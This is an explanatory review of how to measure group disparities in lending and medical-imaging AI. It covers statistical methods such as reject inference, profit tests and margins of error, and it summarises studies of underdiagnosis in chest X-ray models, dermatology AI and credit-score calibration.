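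A narrower answer requires a stronger assumption. Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, find the approval rates for each race that best explain how approvals vary with the estimated race probabilities. Their method is accurate if the proxies are unrelated to approval among applicants of the same race. Neighbourhood violates this assumption because it also reflects income. Applied to the two neighbourhoods above, the method would give an impossible gap of 120 percentage points. The researchers therefore drop location, estimate race from surnames alone, and adjust the starting probabilities for income. In a partly simulated test on 2023 mortgage data from one city, Los Angeles, the typical error in the Black–white adverse impact ratio was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 10.6 for fractional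 counting. All three researchers work at Stratyfy, a company that sells credit-risk software.

### Collecting sensitive data under the EU AI Act

European law allows some developers to collect the missing group data. EU data protection rules restrict the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin and health but not sex or age. The AI Act of 2024 makes an exception for developers of high-risk systems who need such data to find and correct bias. They may use it only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and they must restrict access to it and delete it afterwards.

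Amendments in force since 27 July 2026 widen the exception, which is now in Article 4a. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* describes it as an extended legal basis for processing sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and mitigate bias. A lender that wants to use the exception still has to obtain the data, for instance by persuading applicants to state their ethnicity.

The amendments also delay the Act's duties for high-risk systems, including the duty to check training data for bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) puts this delay first among the changes companies should attend to. Annex III lists credit scoring of individuals and triage of emergency patients as high-risk uses, and the duties for those uses start on 2 December 2027. Diagnostic software that counts as a medical device comes under Annex I if an outside body must assess it before sale, and the duties for it start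 on 2 August 2028.

### Outcomes that nobody observed

Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 30 of those 600 default, leaving 570 good borrowers. Its wrongful refusal rate, the share of all good borrowers it turned away, also depends on how many of the 400 refused applicants would have repaid. If 10% of them would have defaulted, it turned away 360 of 930 good borrowers, or 39%. If 40% would have defaulted, it turned away 240 of 810, or 30%. Two groups could therefore have identical loan records but wrongful refusal rates nine percentage points apart.

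Lenders deal with this through reject inference, a family of methods for estimating how refused applicants would have repaid. A common version has four steps:

1. The lender fits a model of default to its approved loans.
2. It uses the model to estimate a default risk for each refused applicant.
3. It assigns outcomes to match. Of 50 refused applicants with an estimated risk of 20%, it counts 10 as defaulters and 40 as good borrowers.
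4. It calculates error rates, or trains a new model, on approved and refused applicants together.

These steps assume that approved and refused applicants with the same recorded details would default equally often. The assumption fails when the original decision drew on information outside the file. If a loan officer interviewed applicants with thin credit files and approved only the most convincing, those approved probably repay more often than refused applicants with similar files would have. Some lenders respond by assuming that refused applicants default, say, 1.5 times as often as the model predicts, but they cannot check that figure using approved loans. If officers were stricter toward one group, the error in the estimates also differs between the groups that a bias audit compares.

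Another version of reject inference gives extra weight to approved borrowers who resemble refused ones. If the lender approved a quarter of the applicants in a score band, each of those borrowers counts four times. This method relies on the same assumption, and it cannot be used in bands where the lender approved nobody. Records of refused applicants' loans from other lenders contain real outcomes, but they leave out people whom every lender refused. Approving a random sample of applicants below the threshold avoids these assumptions, but the lender will make some bad loans.

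Selective testing in medicine can hide missed disease in the same way. Suppose 100 women have a disease and doctors test the 50 with the clearest symptoms. A model flags 45 of those 50 but only 20 of the other 50. An audit based only on tested patients would give a false negative rate of 10%, while the true rate is 35%. If the hospital records untested patients as healthy, the 20 untested women whom the model correctly flagged will appear as false alarms. Doctors can follow untested patients to see who falls ill later, or test a random sample of them. Recorded diagnoses may be wrong even for tested patients, which has led to disputes over the labels in public chest X-ray collections.

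### Judging a lender by its profits

Lenders observe which approved loans default, so an auditor can compare default rates across groups of borrowers, but inframarginality distorts this comparison as it does comparisons of error rates. A higher default rate in one group may suggest that the lender held that group to a looser standard. However, the standard depends on the riskiest person the lender will still accept, while the default rate is an average over everyone approved.

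Suppose a lender knows every applicant's risk of default exactly. In group A, half the applicants have a 2% risk and half have a 9% risk. In group B, half have a 6% risk and half have a 9% risk. If the lender refuses anyone in either group whose risk is above 10%, it approves everyone, and the default rates are 5.5% in group A and 7.5% in group B. If it then secretly lowers the cut-off for group B to 7%, it refuses half of that group, and the default rate among those it approves falls to 6%. That is still higher than group A's 5.5%, so comparing default rates would suggest that the lender favours group B, even though it holds group B to a stricter standard.

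The economist Gary Becker proposed comparing profits instead. A lender that charges each borrower according to risk should earn about the same on average from every group, however risky its members are. Take one-year loans of $1,000 on which the lender wants to earn 5% and loses everything in a default. If d is the risk of default, the interest rate r must satisfy

(1 − d) × (1 + r) = 1.05

Suppose a lender aims for a 5% return and recovers nothing from borrowers who default. It should charge 7.1% interest to a borrower with a 2% risk of default and 14.1% to one with an 8% risk. If its model estimates women's risk at 8% when their true risk is 5%, they pay 14.1% and the lender earns 0.95 × 1.141 − 1, or about 8.4%. The extra 3.4 points of profit show that the lender has overcharged them.

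*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to about 80,000 personal loans from an online lender and found lower returns on loans to men and to Black borrowers. An auditor can run the test with only repayment records and group labels, without seeing the lender's model. The test assumes that the lender wants the same return from everyone. Many lenders demand higher returns on riskier loans, and a group with more high-risk borrowers would then be more profitable even if the lender priced every loan correctly. An auditor can check for this by comparing the groups' risks and any target returns the lender discloses.

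A profit test cannot detect every form of discrimination. Coots and colleagues point out that a lender could refuse minority applicants at random and offer fair prices to the rest, and the profits would look equal. The test also compares averages, so overcharging some members of a group and undercharging others can cancel out. Outside mortgages, the group labels usually come from BISG, as they did in the fintech audit. The audit cites work by Chernenko and Scharfstein (2023) suggesting that BISG-based estimates may greatly understate racial disparities.

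### Too few patients in a subgroup

Hospitals often have the group labels and diagnoses they need, but for too few people. If a model misses 5 of 50 sick patients in a subgroup, its measured false negative rate is 10%. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error gives

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 50) = 0.083

If a model misses 10% of the 50 sick patients in a group, its true miss rate for that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 18%. Comparing two groups of this size is even less certain. If the model misses 10% in one and 20% in the other, the 10-point gap has a margin of error of about 14 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Reducing the margin for a single 10% rate to 2 points takes about 860 sick patients, which means examining over 17,000 people from one subgroup if the disease affects 5% of them. An auditor who checks 20 subgroups for differences at the 95% level should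 also expect about one false alarm even if the model performs equally well in all of them.

Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, tried to make up for missing patients with synthetic images. They adapted Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from text, to produce chest CT images for a given sex, age and COVID-19 status. They then tested a COVID-19 classifier on three sets of images. The reference set had about 71,000 real images from 746 patients. A smaller set of about 17,000 real images from 187 patients represented the data a hospital might have. The synthetic set matched the reference set in size and demographic make-up.

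When seven subgroups were ranked by the share of disease found, the synthetic images gave the same order as the reference set, a rank correlation of 1.00. The correlation for the small real set was 0.68. The researchers also used both sets to estimate the Matthews correlation coefficient, an accuracy score on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In subgroups with fewer than 1,500 images in the small real set, estimates from the synthetic images differed from the reference by 0.081 on average, and those from the small real set by 0.183. In larger subgroups, the average error was 0.178 for the synthetic images and 0.070 for the small real set.

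The comparison probably overstates how well synthetic images would work in practice, because Ibrahim and colleagues trained their generator on about 70% of the images in the pool from which they later drew the reference set. A hospital with few patients from a subgroup would have few images of that subgroup to train a generator on. The generator was also poor at producing images of the requested age group. When a separate model sorted the images into five age groups, its answer matched the requested group only 33% to 37% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Generating more images reduces random error but would not fix these faults. The results also come from only one generator and one dataset.

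Differences in how severely ill patients are can also produce a gap between subgroups. For example, a model might miss 5% of severe cases and 30% of mild ones, in both men and women. If 80% of sick men at a hospital have severe disease but only 40% of sick women do, the model will miss 10% of the men's cases and 20% of the women's. Comparing men and women with equally severe disease would show no gap, even though the model misses twice as large a share of sick women overall.

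## Measured error gaps in medical image diagnosis

Most measurements of error gaps in medical imaging come from chest X-rays, because several hospitals have released large collections of them along with each patient's age and sex. Much of the research uses MIMIC-CXR from a hospital in Boston, CheXpert from Stanford Hospital, and ChestX-ray14 from the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health. Researchers can also link MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert to patients' recorded race.

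The labels on these X-rays come from radiologists' reports rather than confirmed diagnoses. A radiologist wrote each report during routine care, and software later searched it for conditions such as pneumonia, a fracture or a collapsed lung. If the software found none of the conditions on its list, it labelled the image "no finding".

### Sick patients whom a model calls healthy

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained a neural network on each of the three collections and then on all of them together, which held 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. The network received only the images, not the patients' race, sex or age. The researchers had race and insurance records only for MIMIC-CXR, where 68% of the images with a recorded race came from white patients, 19% from Black patients and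 6% from Hispanic patients. About 9% came from patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, which the researchers used as a rough indicator of poverty.

The study measured underdiagnosis by the false positive rate of the "no finding" label. A positive result here means a clear chest, so a false positive is a patient whose record lists a disease but whom the model labels healthy. If 200 patients have a recorded disease and the model labels 50 of them "no finding", the false positive rate of that label is 25%. If disease is instead treated as the positive result, the same 25% is a false negative rate.

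With one threshold for everyone, the MIMIC-CXR model had higher underdiagnosis rates for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid. Rates were often higher still for patients in two of these groups. Hispanic women had a higher rate than white women, and the highest rates were among patients under 20 who were also female, Black or insured by Medicaid. In CheXpert and the combined data, women and younger patients also had the highest rates. In ChestX-ray14, however, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates. The researchers suggest that small numbers may partly explain this, and note that the hospital admits only patients with illnesses that its institutes are studying.

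The groups with the most underdiagnosis generally had the fewest false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and her co-authors conclude that the model labeled people in these groups healthy too readily, since more random errors alone would have raised both rates. Yet its "healthy" labels were correct more often for women and young people than for men and older people, because disease was less common among women and especially among the young. The dispute over COMPAS involved the same conflict between equal error rates and equally reliable labels.

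### Whether the data could have produced the gap

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, objected that the mix of patients in the data could produce such a pattern even if a model recognised disease equally well in every group. In CheXpert, 9% of Black women over 40 and 21% of those under 40 are labelled "no finding". Suppose a 60-year-old and a 30-year-old from these groups have similar X-rays, of a kind five times as common among healthy people as among sick people. Multiplying each group's odds of being healthy by five gives a 33% probability that the older woman is healthy and 57% for the younger. With a threshold of 50%, a model that can tell their ages from the images calls only the younger woman healthy. If both are ill, the model has underdiagnosed only the younger woman, although both probabilities were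 correct.

Bernhardt and her colleagues consider this kind of gap correctable, for example by resampling the data or adjusting the thresholds. Wrong labels are a harder problem. Suppose doctors have overlooked disease in some women and recorded "no finding". A biased model that repeats their mistakes will look accurate because it matches the records, while a fair model that spots the disease will appear to raise false alarms in women. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues drew their training and test images from the same collections, so any such mistakes affected both. But overlooked disease alone would not explain their result, because it would make a fair model appear to raise more false alarms in the neglected groups, and those groups had fewer false alarms.

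*Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (Mukherjee, Shen and Liu, 2022) made a related objection, and the 2021 team replied to both critiques in *Nature Medicine*. In their original paper, they had already argued that underdiagnosis rates should be equal even where disease is rarer in one group, because a sick member of that group whom the model misses still goes without treatment. They also accepted that the labels might contain doctors' underdiagnosis, and warned that a model could then add its own errors to the doctors'.

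In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022), a radiologist read 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that labelling software had marked "no finding" and agreed with only 64.1% of the labels. Agreement did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, but it was lowest for patients over 80 and highest for those aged 18 to 40. Labelling errors may therefore help explain why models do worse on older patients, but there is little sign that they caused the gaps by race.

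The check only partly answers the objection. The radiologist saw the reports but not the X-rays, and so could not notice disease that the original doctor had missed. The check also covered only patients labeled healthy, while the underdiagnosis rate counts only patients labeled ill.

### A model trained without disease labels

If faulty disease labels were the main cause of these gaps, a model trained without disease labels might treat groups more equally. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested such a model, CheXzero, in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*. CheXzero learned by matching MIMIC-CXR images to radiologists' reports. To test for pneumonia, a user gives it an X-ray and two sentences, "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia", and the model calculates which sentence fits the image better. It can still learn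 any bias in how radiologists write their reports.

Yang and his co-authors used five image collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. They compared the model with three radiologists on 666 CheXpert images. For three conditions, including fluid around the lungs, the model was about as accurate as the radiologists or better, with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.94. But its underdiagnosis rates differed more than the radiologists' did by sex, age and race, and between white men and Black women.

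The comparison by race probably includes few Black patients. If the 666 images had the same racial mix as CheXpert as a whole, about 36 would be of Black patients, and only some of those patients would have any given condition. The paper reports p-values as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶, which the researchers' test could not produce from 666 images. These values probably reflect the number of times a computer resampled the data, and are a poor guide to how well the result would hold in new patients. The reference diagnoses also came from radiologists, who may make some of the same errors as the radiologists being tested.

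The researchers also measured underdiagnosis in MIMIC-CXR, a far larger dataset, where the model wrongly labelled patients healthy more often if they were female, Black or aged 18 to 40. The underdiagnosis rate was around 20 percentage points higher for women aged 18 to 40 than for women over 80, with more than 25,000 images in each group. Younger patients had also fared worst in most of the 2021 data.

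In PadChest, a Spanish collection, Yang and colleagues tested 48 findings that the model could recognise reasonably well. Underdiagnosis rates for men and women differed by more than 5 percentage points for 31 findings. Rates for patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 differed by more than 20 points for 45 findings. The largest gap by sex was 24 points, for multiple lung nodules. The largest gap by age was 100 points, for breathing tubes in the neck, so the model detected every tube in one age group and none in the other. Only 163 images across all ages showed these tubes, so one of the age groups may have been tiny.

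Yang and his co-authors then compared CheXzero with a conventional model trained on disease labels that was about as accurate overall. CheXzero had smaller gaps on MIMIC-CXR test images, but the conventional model generally had smaller gaps on the other four collections. Training without disease labels therefore did not reliably reduce the gaps.

### Similar ranking but different false alarm rates

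A model with the same AUC in every group can still have unequal error rates when all groups share one threshold. Zhang and colleagues found signs of this in their standard model. At a fixed threshold, it missed disease more often in Black patients than in white patients but gave Black patients fewer false alarms, and the two groups' AUCs did not differ significantly.

In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in a much larger set of 117 chest X-ray models. They built these by adding a simple classifier for each of 13 findings to each of nine public image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. They gave each model one threshold, set so that it found 80% of the cases in a validation sample. They then compared white, Black, Asian and Hispanic patients within each hospital, measured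 the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest values, and estimated how large a gap would arise by chance.

| Gap between race groups | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant gap in AUC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Median gap in AUC (expected by chance) | 0.060 (0.046) | 0.034 (0.033) |
| Models with a significant gap in the share of cases found | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
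| Models with a significant gap in false alarms | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median gap in false alarms (expected by chance) | 11.8 points (3.8) | 5.9 points (2.9) |

A false alarm here means that the model flags a finding the X-ray does not show, so these gaps concern overdiagnosis. In the typical MIMIC-CXR model, one group had about 12 more false alarms than another per 100 X-rays without the finding. The group with the fewest false alarms also tended to have the most missed cases, as one would expect if the model gave that group lower scores. Lotfinia and colleagues found the same pattern in 299 further models, including some whose encoders had random, untrained weights. This suggests that the gaps do not depend on how developers train the encoder.

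The models may have ranked patients less accurately in some groups than in others, even without a significant gap in AUC. In MIMIC-CXR, a gap would have had to reach about 0.08 to be distinguishable from chance. The share of cases found is even harder to compare, especially for rare findings, because it is calculated only from the X-rays that show a given finding, and most do not. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026) describes a test set of 1,500 Vietnamese chest X-rays with only 3 to 19 cases of each of its five rarest findings, too few to split reliably by age or sex.

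Pooling hospitals can make racial gaps look larger. When Lotfinia and colleagues combined all their chest X-ray collections, the median gap in false-alarm rates between race groups was 21 percentage points, compared with 12 and 6 points within the two hospitals. For example, one model for detecting collapsed lungs raised false alarms in 34% of Asian patients' X-rays and 11% of Hispanic patients'. But all the Hispanic patients came from the Boston hospital and most of the Asian patients from Stanford, so part of that gap may reflect differences between the hospitals.

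Patients' ages and the direction of the X-ray explain only some of the racial gap in false alarms within hospitals. Technicians often X-ray very sick patients in bed, from front to back, and other patients standing, from back to front. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients of similar age at the same hospital whose X-rays were taken from the same direction, the gap was still significant in 88 of the 117 models.

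A shared threshold can also disadvantage groups that no one thought to check. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) used software to search for patients on whom a model did badly, and found one group with medical devices visible in their images and another with X-rays taken from the side. The model's AUC was similar in the two groups, at 0.82 and 0.80, but it detected only 15% of cases in the group with devices and 36% in the other.

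Seyyed-Kalantari, Yang, Lotfinia and their co-authors tested research models rather than products that regulators had cleared for sale. A manufacturer may set a different threshold, and a hospital's patients may differ from those in the public collections, so a product's error gaps could be larger or smaller than the ones these researchers measured.

### Gaps by age, sex and insurance

Age affects both how well models rank patients and where their scores fall relative to the threshold. Within hospitals, Lotfinia and colleagues found that 64 of the 117 chest X-ray models had a significant age gap in AUC and 116 had one in false alarms. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that a model did best on patients aged 40 to 64 in all three collections tested. Using MIMIC-CXR, Zhang and colleagues found that models had much lower AUCs for older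 patients, who often have several conditions at once.

Models are worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones among the old, but they underdiagnose the young more often. Both can happen because clear chests are more common among the young. Younger patients' X-rays therefore get higher scores for "no finding", so a shared threshold misses more of their disease, even if the model separates sick from healthy patients better in that group.

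Age can also explain gaps that seem to have another cause. In Lotfinia and colleagues' data, patients aged 60 or over accounted for 81% of the X-rays of people with Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for older people, but only 28% of those with Medicaid and 32% of those with private insurance. Within hospitals, AUC differed significantly by insurance in 59 of the 117 models. When the researchers compared patients of similar ages, no significant AUC gap remained, although the smaller groups also made gaps harder to detect.

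The evidence on sex is less consistent. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets* found that its model did better on men in CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and PadChest. Lotfinia and colleagues, who tested the gaps for statistical significance, found no significant AUC gap between men and women in CheXpert or ChestX-ray14. In PadChest, 8 of 54 models had a significant AUC gap, and 7 of those detected enlarged hearts and did better on women. Significant gaps in false alarm rates were more common, appearing in 93 of the 117 models in MIMIC-CXR but in none of the 54 in ChestX-ray14.

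Results are also mixed for other types of scan. Gaur, Vitale and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening*, tested Sybil, a model that estimates future lung cancer risk from a CT scan. Its AUC was 0.88 for women and 0.81 for men, a significant difference. In eye disease, *Evaluate underdiagnosis and overdiagnosis bias of deep learning model* (2023) found that errors in diagnosing glaucoma mostly affected women and people under 60. The eight glaucoma models that Lotfinia and colleagues tested had no significant gaps by sex, race or ethnicity, but their false alarm rates typically differed by 42 percentage points between the age groups with the highest and lowest rates.

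### Skin tone and doctors who use AI

Many skin diseases look different on light and dark skin. The rash of Lyme disease, for example, is often red or pink on light skin but may look brown, black or purple on dark skin. Researchers usually classify skin tone with the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest).

An early source of evidence was Diverse Dermatology Images, a collection of 656 images that Daneshjou and colleagues published in 2022. Lotfinia and colleagues cite that work as having reported differences between groups of patients. They tested eight models that classify skin lesions as benign or malignant, using images from this collection and a larger one, and found no significant gap between skin types in AUC, missed cancers or false alarms. Only 689 of the 5,000 test images showed type V or VI skin, and an AUC gap typically had to reach about 0.07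 to be significant. The models had also trained on other images from the same collections, which probably made the test easier than one using photographs from a new clinic.

Even a model that is equally accurate on all skin tones can widen the gap in doctors' diagnostic accuracy between skin tones. For *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) recruited 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors from 39 countries for an online experiment with 364 images of 46 skin diseases. For each image, a doctor typed up to three possible diagnoses, saw the AI's suggestion and decided whether to add it to the list or make it the leading diagnosis.

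Without AI, dermatologists included the right disease among their three diagnoses for 38% of images, and primary-care doctors for 19%. Dermatologists' leading diagnosis was correct 5 percentage points less often on dark skin (types V and VI) than on lighter skin, and primary-care doctors' was correct 3 points less often. Primary-care doctors who saw mostly or only white patients had a larger gap, 7 points, when any of their three diagnoses could count as correct. Dermatologists were also less likely to recommend a biopsy for cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a potentially fatal cancer, when the patient had dark skin.

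The AI named the right disease 47% of the time and was about equally accurate across skin tones. On the eight main diseases, its suggestions raised the accuracy of leading diagnoses from 27% to 36% among dermatologists and from 13% to 22% among primary-care doctors. Primary-care doctors improved on dark skin too, but by less, so their gap between skin tones grew by 5 points. The gap did not widen significantly among dermatologists.

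Groh and his co-authors suggest that generalists may know too little about how diseases look on dark skin to tell which of the AI's suggestions to rule out. When the AI was wrong, doctors replaced a correct leading diagnosis with its suggestion in fewer than 2% of cases. When the AI was wrong and so were all three of the doctor's own diagnoses, dermatologists adopted the AI's answer as their leading diagnosis 10% of the time, and primary-care doctors did so 14% of the time.

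The layout of the screen also affected the results. The button for replacing the leading diagnosis appeared at the top of the list for some doctors and at the bottom for others. When it was at the bottom, fewer doctors used it, and the accuracy of leading diagnoses was 12 points lower for dermatologists and 7 points lower for primary-care doctors.

Doctors in this experiment had only a single photograph, while in a clinic they can question patients and examine them in better light. The researchers also chose the eight main diseases partly because three dermatologists expected them to show a gap between skin tones, so the average gap across all skin diseases may be smaller.

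## Measured gaps in credit scoring and loan pricing

Studies of lending measure four easily confused gaps between groups: approval rates, prices (interest and fees), accuracy (usually measured by AUC) and calibration. A calibration gap exists when people with the same score default at different rates depending on their group.

Different gaps at a single lender can favour different groups. Suppose a lender refuses 30% of applicants from group A and 15% from group B, and charges group A more interest on average. Both gaps disadvantage group A. But if group A's borrowers default more often than their scores predict, the calibration gap favours them, because the lender has treated them as safer than they are.

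### Approvals and prices in US mortgage lending

In 2018 and 2019, US mortgage lenders refused about 18% of Black applicants, more than twice the rate for white applicants. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) studied how much of this gap came from lenders treating similar applicants differently. They used the confidential records lenders must file on mortgage applications, including credit scores and the recommendation of an automated underwriting system. Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and federal loan programmes set the rules for these systems, which may not use race or neighbourhood. The lender makes the final decision and can be stricter than the software.

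Much of the gap in refusals reflected differences that existed before lenders made their decisions. Black applicants' credit scores averaged more than 40 points below those of white applicants, and the software recommended approval for them less often. With the recommendation, credit score, debts, size of the loan relative to the home's value and other risk factors held constant, lenders still refused Black applicants about 2 percentage points more often than white applicants. The remaining gap was about 1 point for Hispanic and Asian applicants. A study of Boston lenders in the early 1990s had found a gap of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants.

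Even the remaining 1 to 2 points may not all be discrimination, because lenders also know things that the records omit, such as an applicant's savings. If those unrecorded factors explain the gap, it should be largest at lenders that are strict with everyone. Bhutta and his co-authors found this pattern when they measured strictness by how readily each lender refused white applicants with a given record. The unexplained gap was close to zero at the most lenient lenders. That fits their explanation but does not prove it, since a lender that refuses hardly anyone cannot have a large gap, whatever the cause.

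Estimates of the approval gap depend heavily on what researchers control for. In a 2022 study that covers online "fintech" lenders, Bartlett and co-authors estimated gaps of 7 to 10 points, but Bhutta and colleagues point out that this estimate does not control for applicants' credit scores. Controlling for the score, however, removes any part of the gap that the score itself creates, so a score that was unfair to one group would go unnoticed.

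Price gaps among people who got a mortgage were small. Black borrowers paid 0.01 percentage points more interest than otherwise similar white borrowers, and Hispanic borrowers paid 0.02 points more. These gaps add $1 to $2 to the monthly payment on a $200,000 loan. Upfront fees on a loan of that size were about $40 higher for Black borrowers and about $80 higher for Hispanic borrowers. The researchers also found that lenders gave minority borrowers worse service, which would not show up in approval rates or prices.

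### How noisy scores cause wrongful refusals

In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) linked credit files for 50 million Americans to property and demographic records and tested how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted default in the two years after a mortgage application. Refused applicants have no mortgage record, so the researchers counted falling at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan as default. The score's AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

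A score can be right on average and still cause wrongful refusals if it is noisy, meaning that it often lands well above or below a person's true creditworthiness. A lender that knows a score is noisy will give it less weight and rely more on what is typical of similar applicants. In Blattner and Nelson's model the lender's best estimate is a weighted average:

estimate = (h × s + h₀ × m) / (h + h₀)

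Here, s is the applicant's score, and m is the average creditworthiness in the applicant's group. The weight h is the score's precision, or 1 divided by the variance of its noise. The weight h₀ is 1 divided by the variance of true creditworthiness within the group.

Suppose the group average is 600, the lender approves anyone with an estimate of at least 660, and an applicant scores 700. If h is three times h₀, the estimate is (3 × 700 + 600) / 4 = 675, and the applicant gets the loan. Blattner and Nelson estimate that the noise in minority applicants' scores has a standard deviation 2.2 times as large as in other applicants' scores. This divides h by 2.2², or 4.84, so the same score of 700 gives an estimate of only 638. The lender then refuses the loan because the score is not reliable enough, even though it is good and no prejudice is involved.

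Noise can also help an applicant. If the group average is 700 and the applicant scores 640, a lender using the precise score estimates 655 and refuses the loan, while a lender using the noisy score estimates 677 and approves it. Noise therefore reduces approvals when the typical applicant falls below the cut-off. The typical minority applicant did so in Blattner and Nelson's data, where lenders approved about 35% of minority applicants and more than half of other applicants.

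Blattner and Nelson built their own model from up to 219 items in the credit files of 364,979 mortgage applicants to test whether a better model would remove the noise. Training separate models for each group did not meaningfully narrow the accuracy gap, nor did giving the smaller groups more weight in training.

The contents of the files mattered much more. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two. The score was also less accurate for people who had defaulted before. These differences explained about half of the accuracy gap. Most of the rest was among people with no recorded default, perhaps because their incomes are less stable or because some lenders do not report missed payments. Adding records of payday loans, which ordinary credit files leave out,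 did not help.

Blattner and Nelson then estimated how equally precise scores would change mortgage approvals. To measure the risk of applicants near the cut-off, they used the timing of inspections under the Community Reinvestment Act, a US law that encourages banks to lend in poorer areas. Banks make more loans there shortly before an inspection, and defaults on those extra loans show the risk of borrowers who only just qualify. They used these estimates to simulate a market in which minority applicants' scores were as precise as everyone else's.

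With more precise credit scores, minority applicants' approval rate rose by 8 percentage points, closing about half of the gap. Nearly half of the increase came from lenders rejecting fewer people whose true risk was low enough for a loan. Low-income applicants' approval rate rose by only 0.8 points, partly because the more precise scores also identified risky applicants whom lenders had been approving by mistake.

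These figures show how much noise may matter, but they are not a forecast. The simulation leaves out interest rates and assumes perfect competition among lenders. It also lets lenders weigh each score against the average for the applicant's own group, which a US lender is not allowed to do by race. It includes no method for making a credit file with two accounts as informative as one with twelve.

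### Machine learning applied to the same credit files

Lenders have traditionally used logistic regression, which gives each factor a fixed weight and adds them up. Machine learning can find more complicated patterns in the same data. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on US mortgages. According to the researchers' VoxEU column, the dataset contained about 10 million loans made between 2009 and 2013, and the machine learning methods included the random forest, which combines many decision trees.

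Fuster and colleagues describe two ways in which a more flexible model could affect groups differently. It might capture real relationships between a borrower's finances and default that a simple formula misses, and it might also infer a borrower's race from a combination of permitted inputs. They found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from a switch to the more flexible model. Approvals would probably rise in every group, but average loan prices could rise for Black and Hispanic borrowers.

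A more accurate model can raise one group's average loan price. Suppose a simple model rates everyone in two groups of 100 borrowers as equally risky, and the lender charges them all 6%. A more accurate model separates safer borrowers, who now pay 5%, from riskier ones, who pay 7%. If one group has 60 riskier borrowers and 40 safer ones, its average price rises to 6.2%. If the other has 40 riskier borrowers and 60 safer ones, its average falls to 5.8%. The groups now pay different average prices, although everyone still has a loan and prices match risk more closely than before.

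Albanesi and Vamossy's *Credit Scores* (2024) reports more favourable results for machine learning. They trained a model on credit files from a panel of 1 million US households and compared it with a widely used commercial score. The model's average AUC was about 0.91, against 0.85 for the score. They calculate that the score puts 41% of consumers in a risk band that does not match their actual chance of default. Accuracy improved most for young, low-income and minority borrowers, and the model generally ranked them as safer than the score did. One reason is that it gave less weight to length of credit history and recent credit applications.

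This seems to contradict Blattner and Nelson, who found that better modelling made little difference. The results may differ partly because Blattner and Nelson's machine learning models were only about as accurate as the commercial score, which left little improvement to divide between groups. Albanesi and Vamossy also studied all borrowers, not just mortgage applicants. Their data included ZIP codes but not race, so their findings about minority borrowers are less certain than those about age.

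### Credit scores that understate differences in repayment

Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked the credit files of more than 25 million Americans to census and tax records, so they did not have to estimate race from names and addresses. The average VantageScore 4.0 in 2020 was 719 for white people and 621 for Black people. But among people with the same score, Black people were more likely than white people to fall behind on their payments later.

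The researchers counted how many people with a credit score of 650 in 2016 fell at least 90 days behind on a bill or debt over the next four years.

| Group | Share who fell at least 90 days behind |
|---|---|
| Black | 61% |
| Hispanic | 52% |
| White | 47% |
| Asian | 39% |

These percentages are much higher than default rates on new loans because they include phone and utility bills sent to debt collectors. The score also understated differences by family background. Among people with a score of 650, 54% of those who grew up in the poorest fifth of families fell behind, compared with 43% of those from the richest fifth. Bakker and colleagues estimate that a score that captured the predictive information in race would have a Black–white gap of about 130 points, up from 100.

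VantageScore Solutions, the company behind the score, had reported in 2022 that it found no such bias. It had used the racial make-up of each ZIP code in place of individuals' race. Bakker and his co-authors got the same result when they repeated the analysis with ZIP codes, and concluded that this substitution was the main reason for the disagreement.

A second test starts from people's later repayment records and looks back at their scores. The 2025 version of *Credit Access in the United States* reports that Black people and those from low-income families had received lower scores than others with the same later repayment record. The score therefore appears too harsh on these groups, although the calibration test suggests that it is too generous to them.

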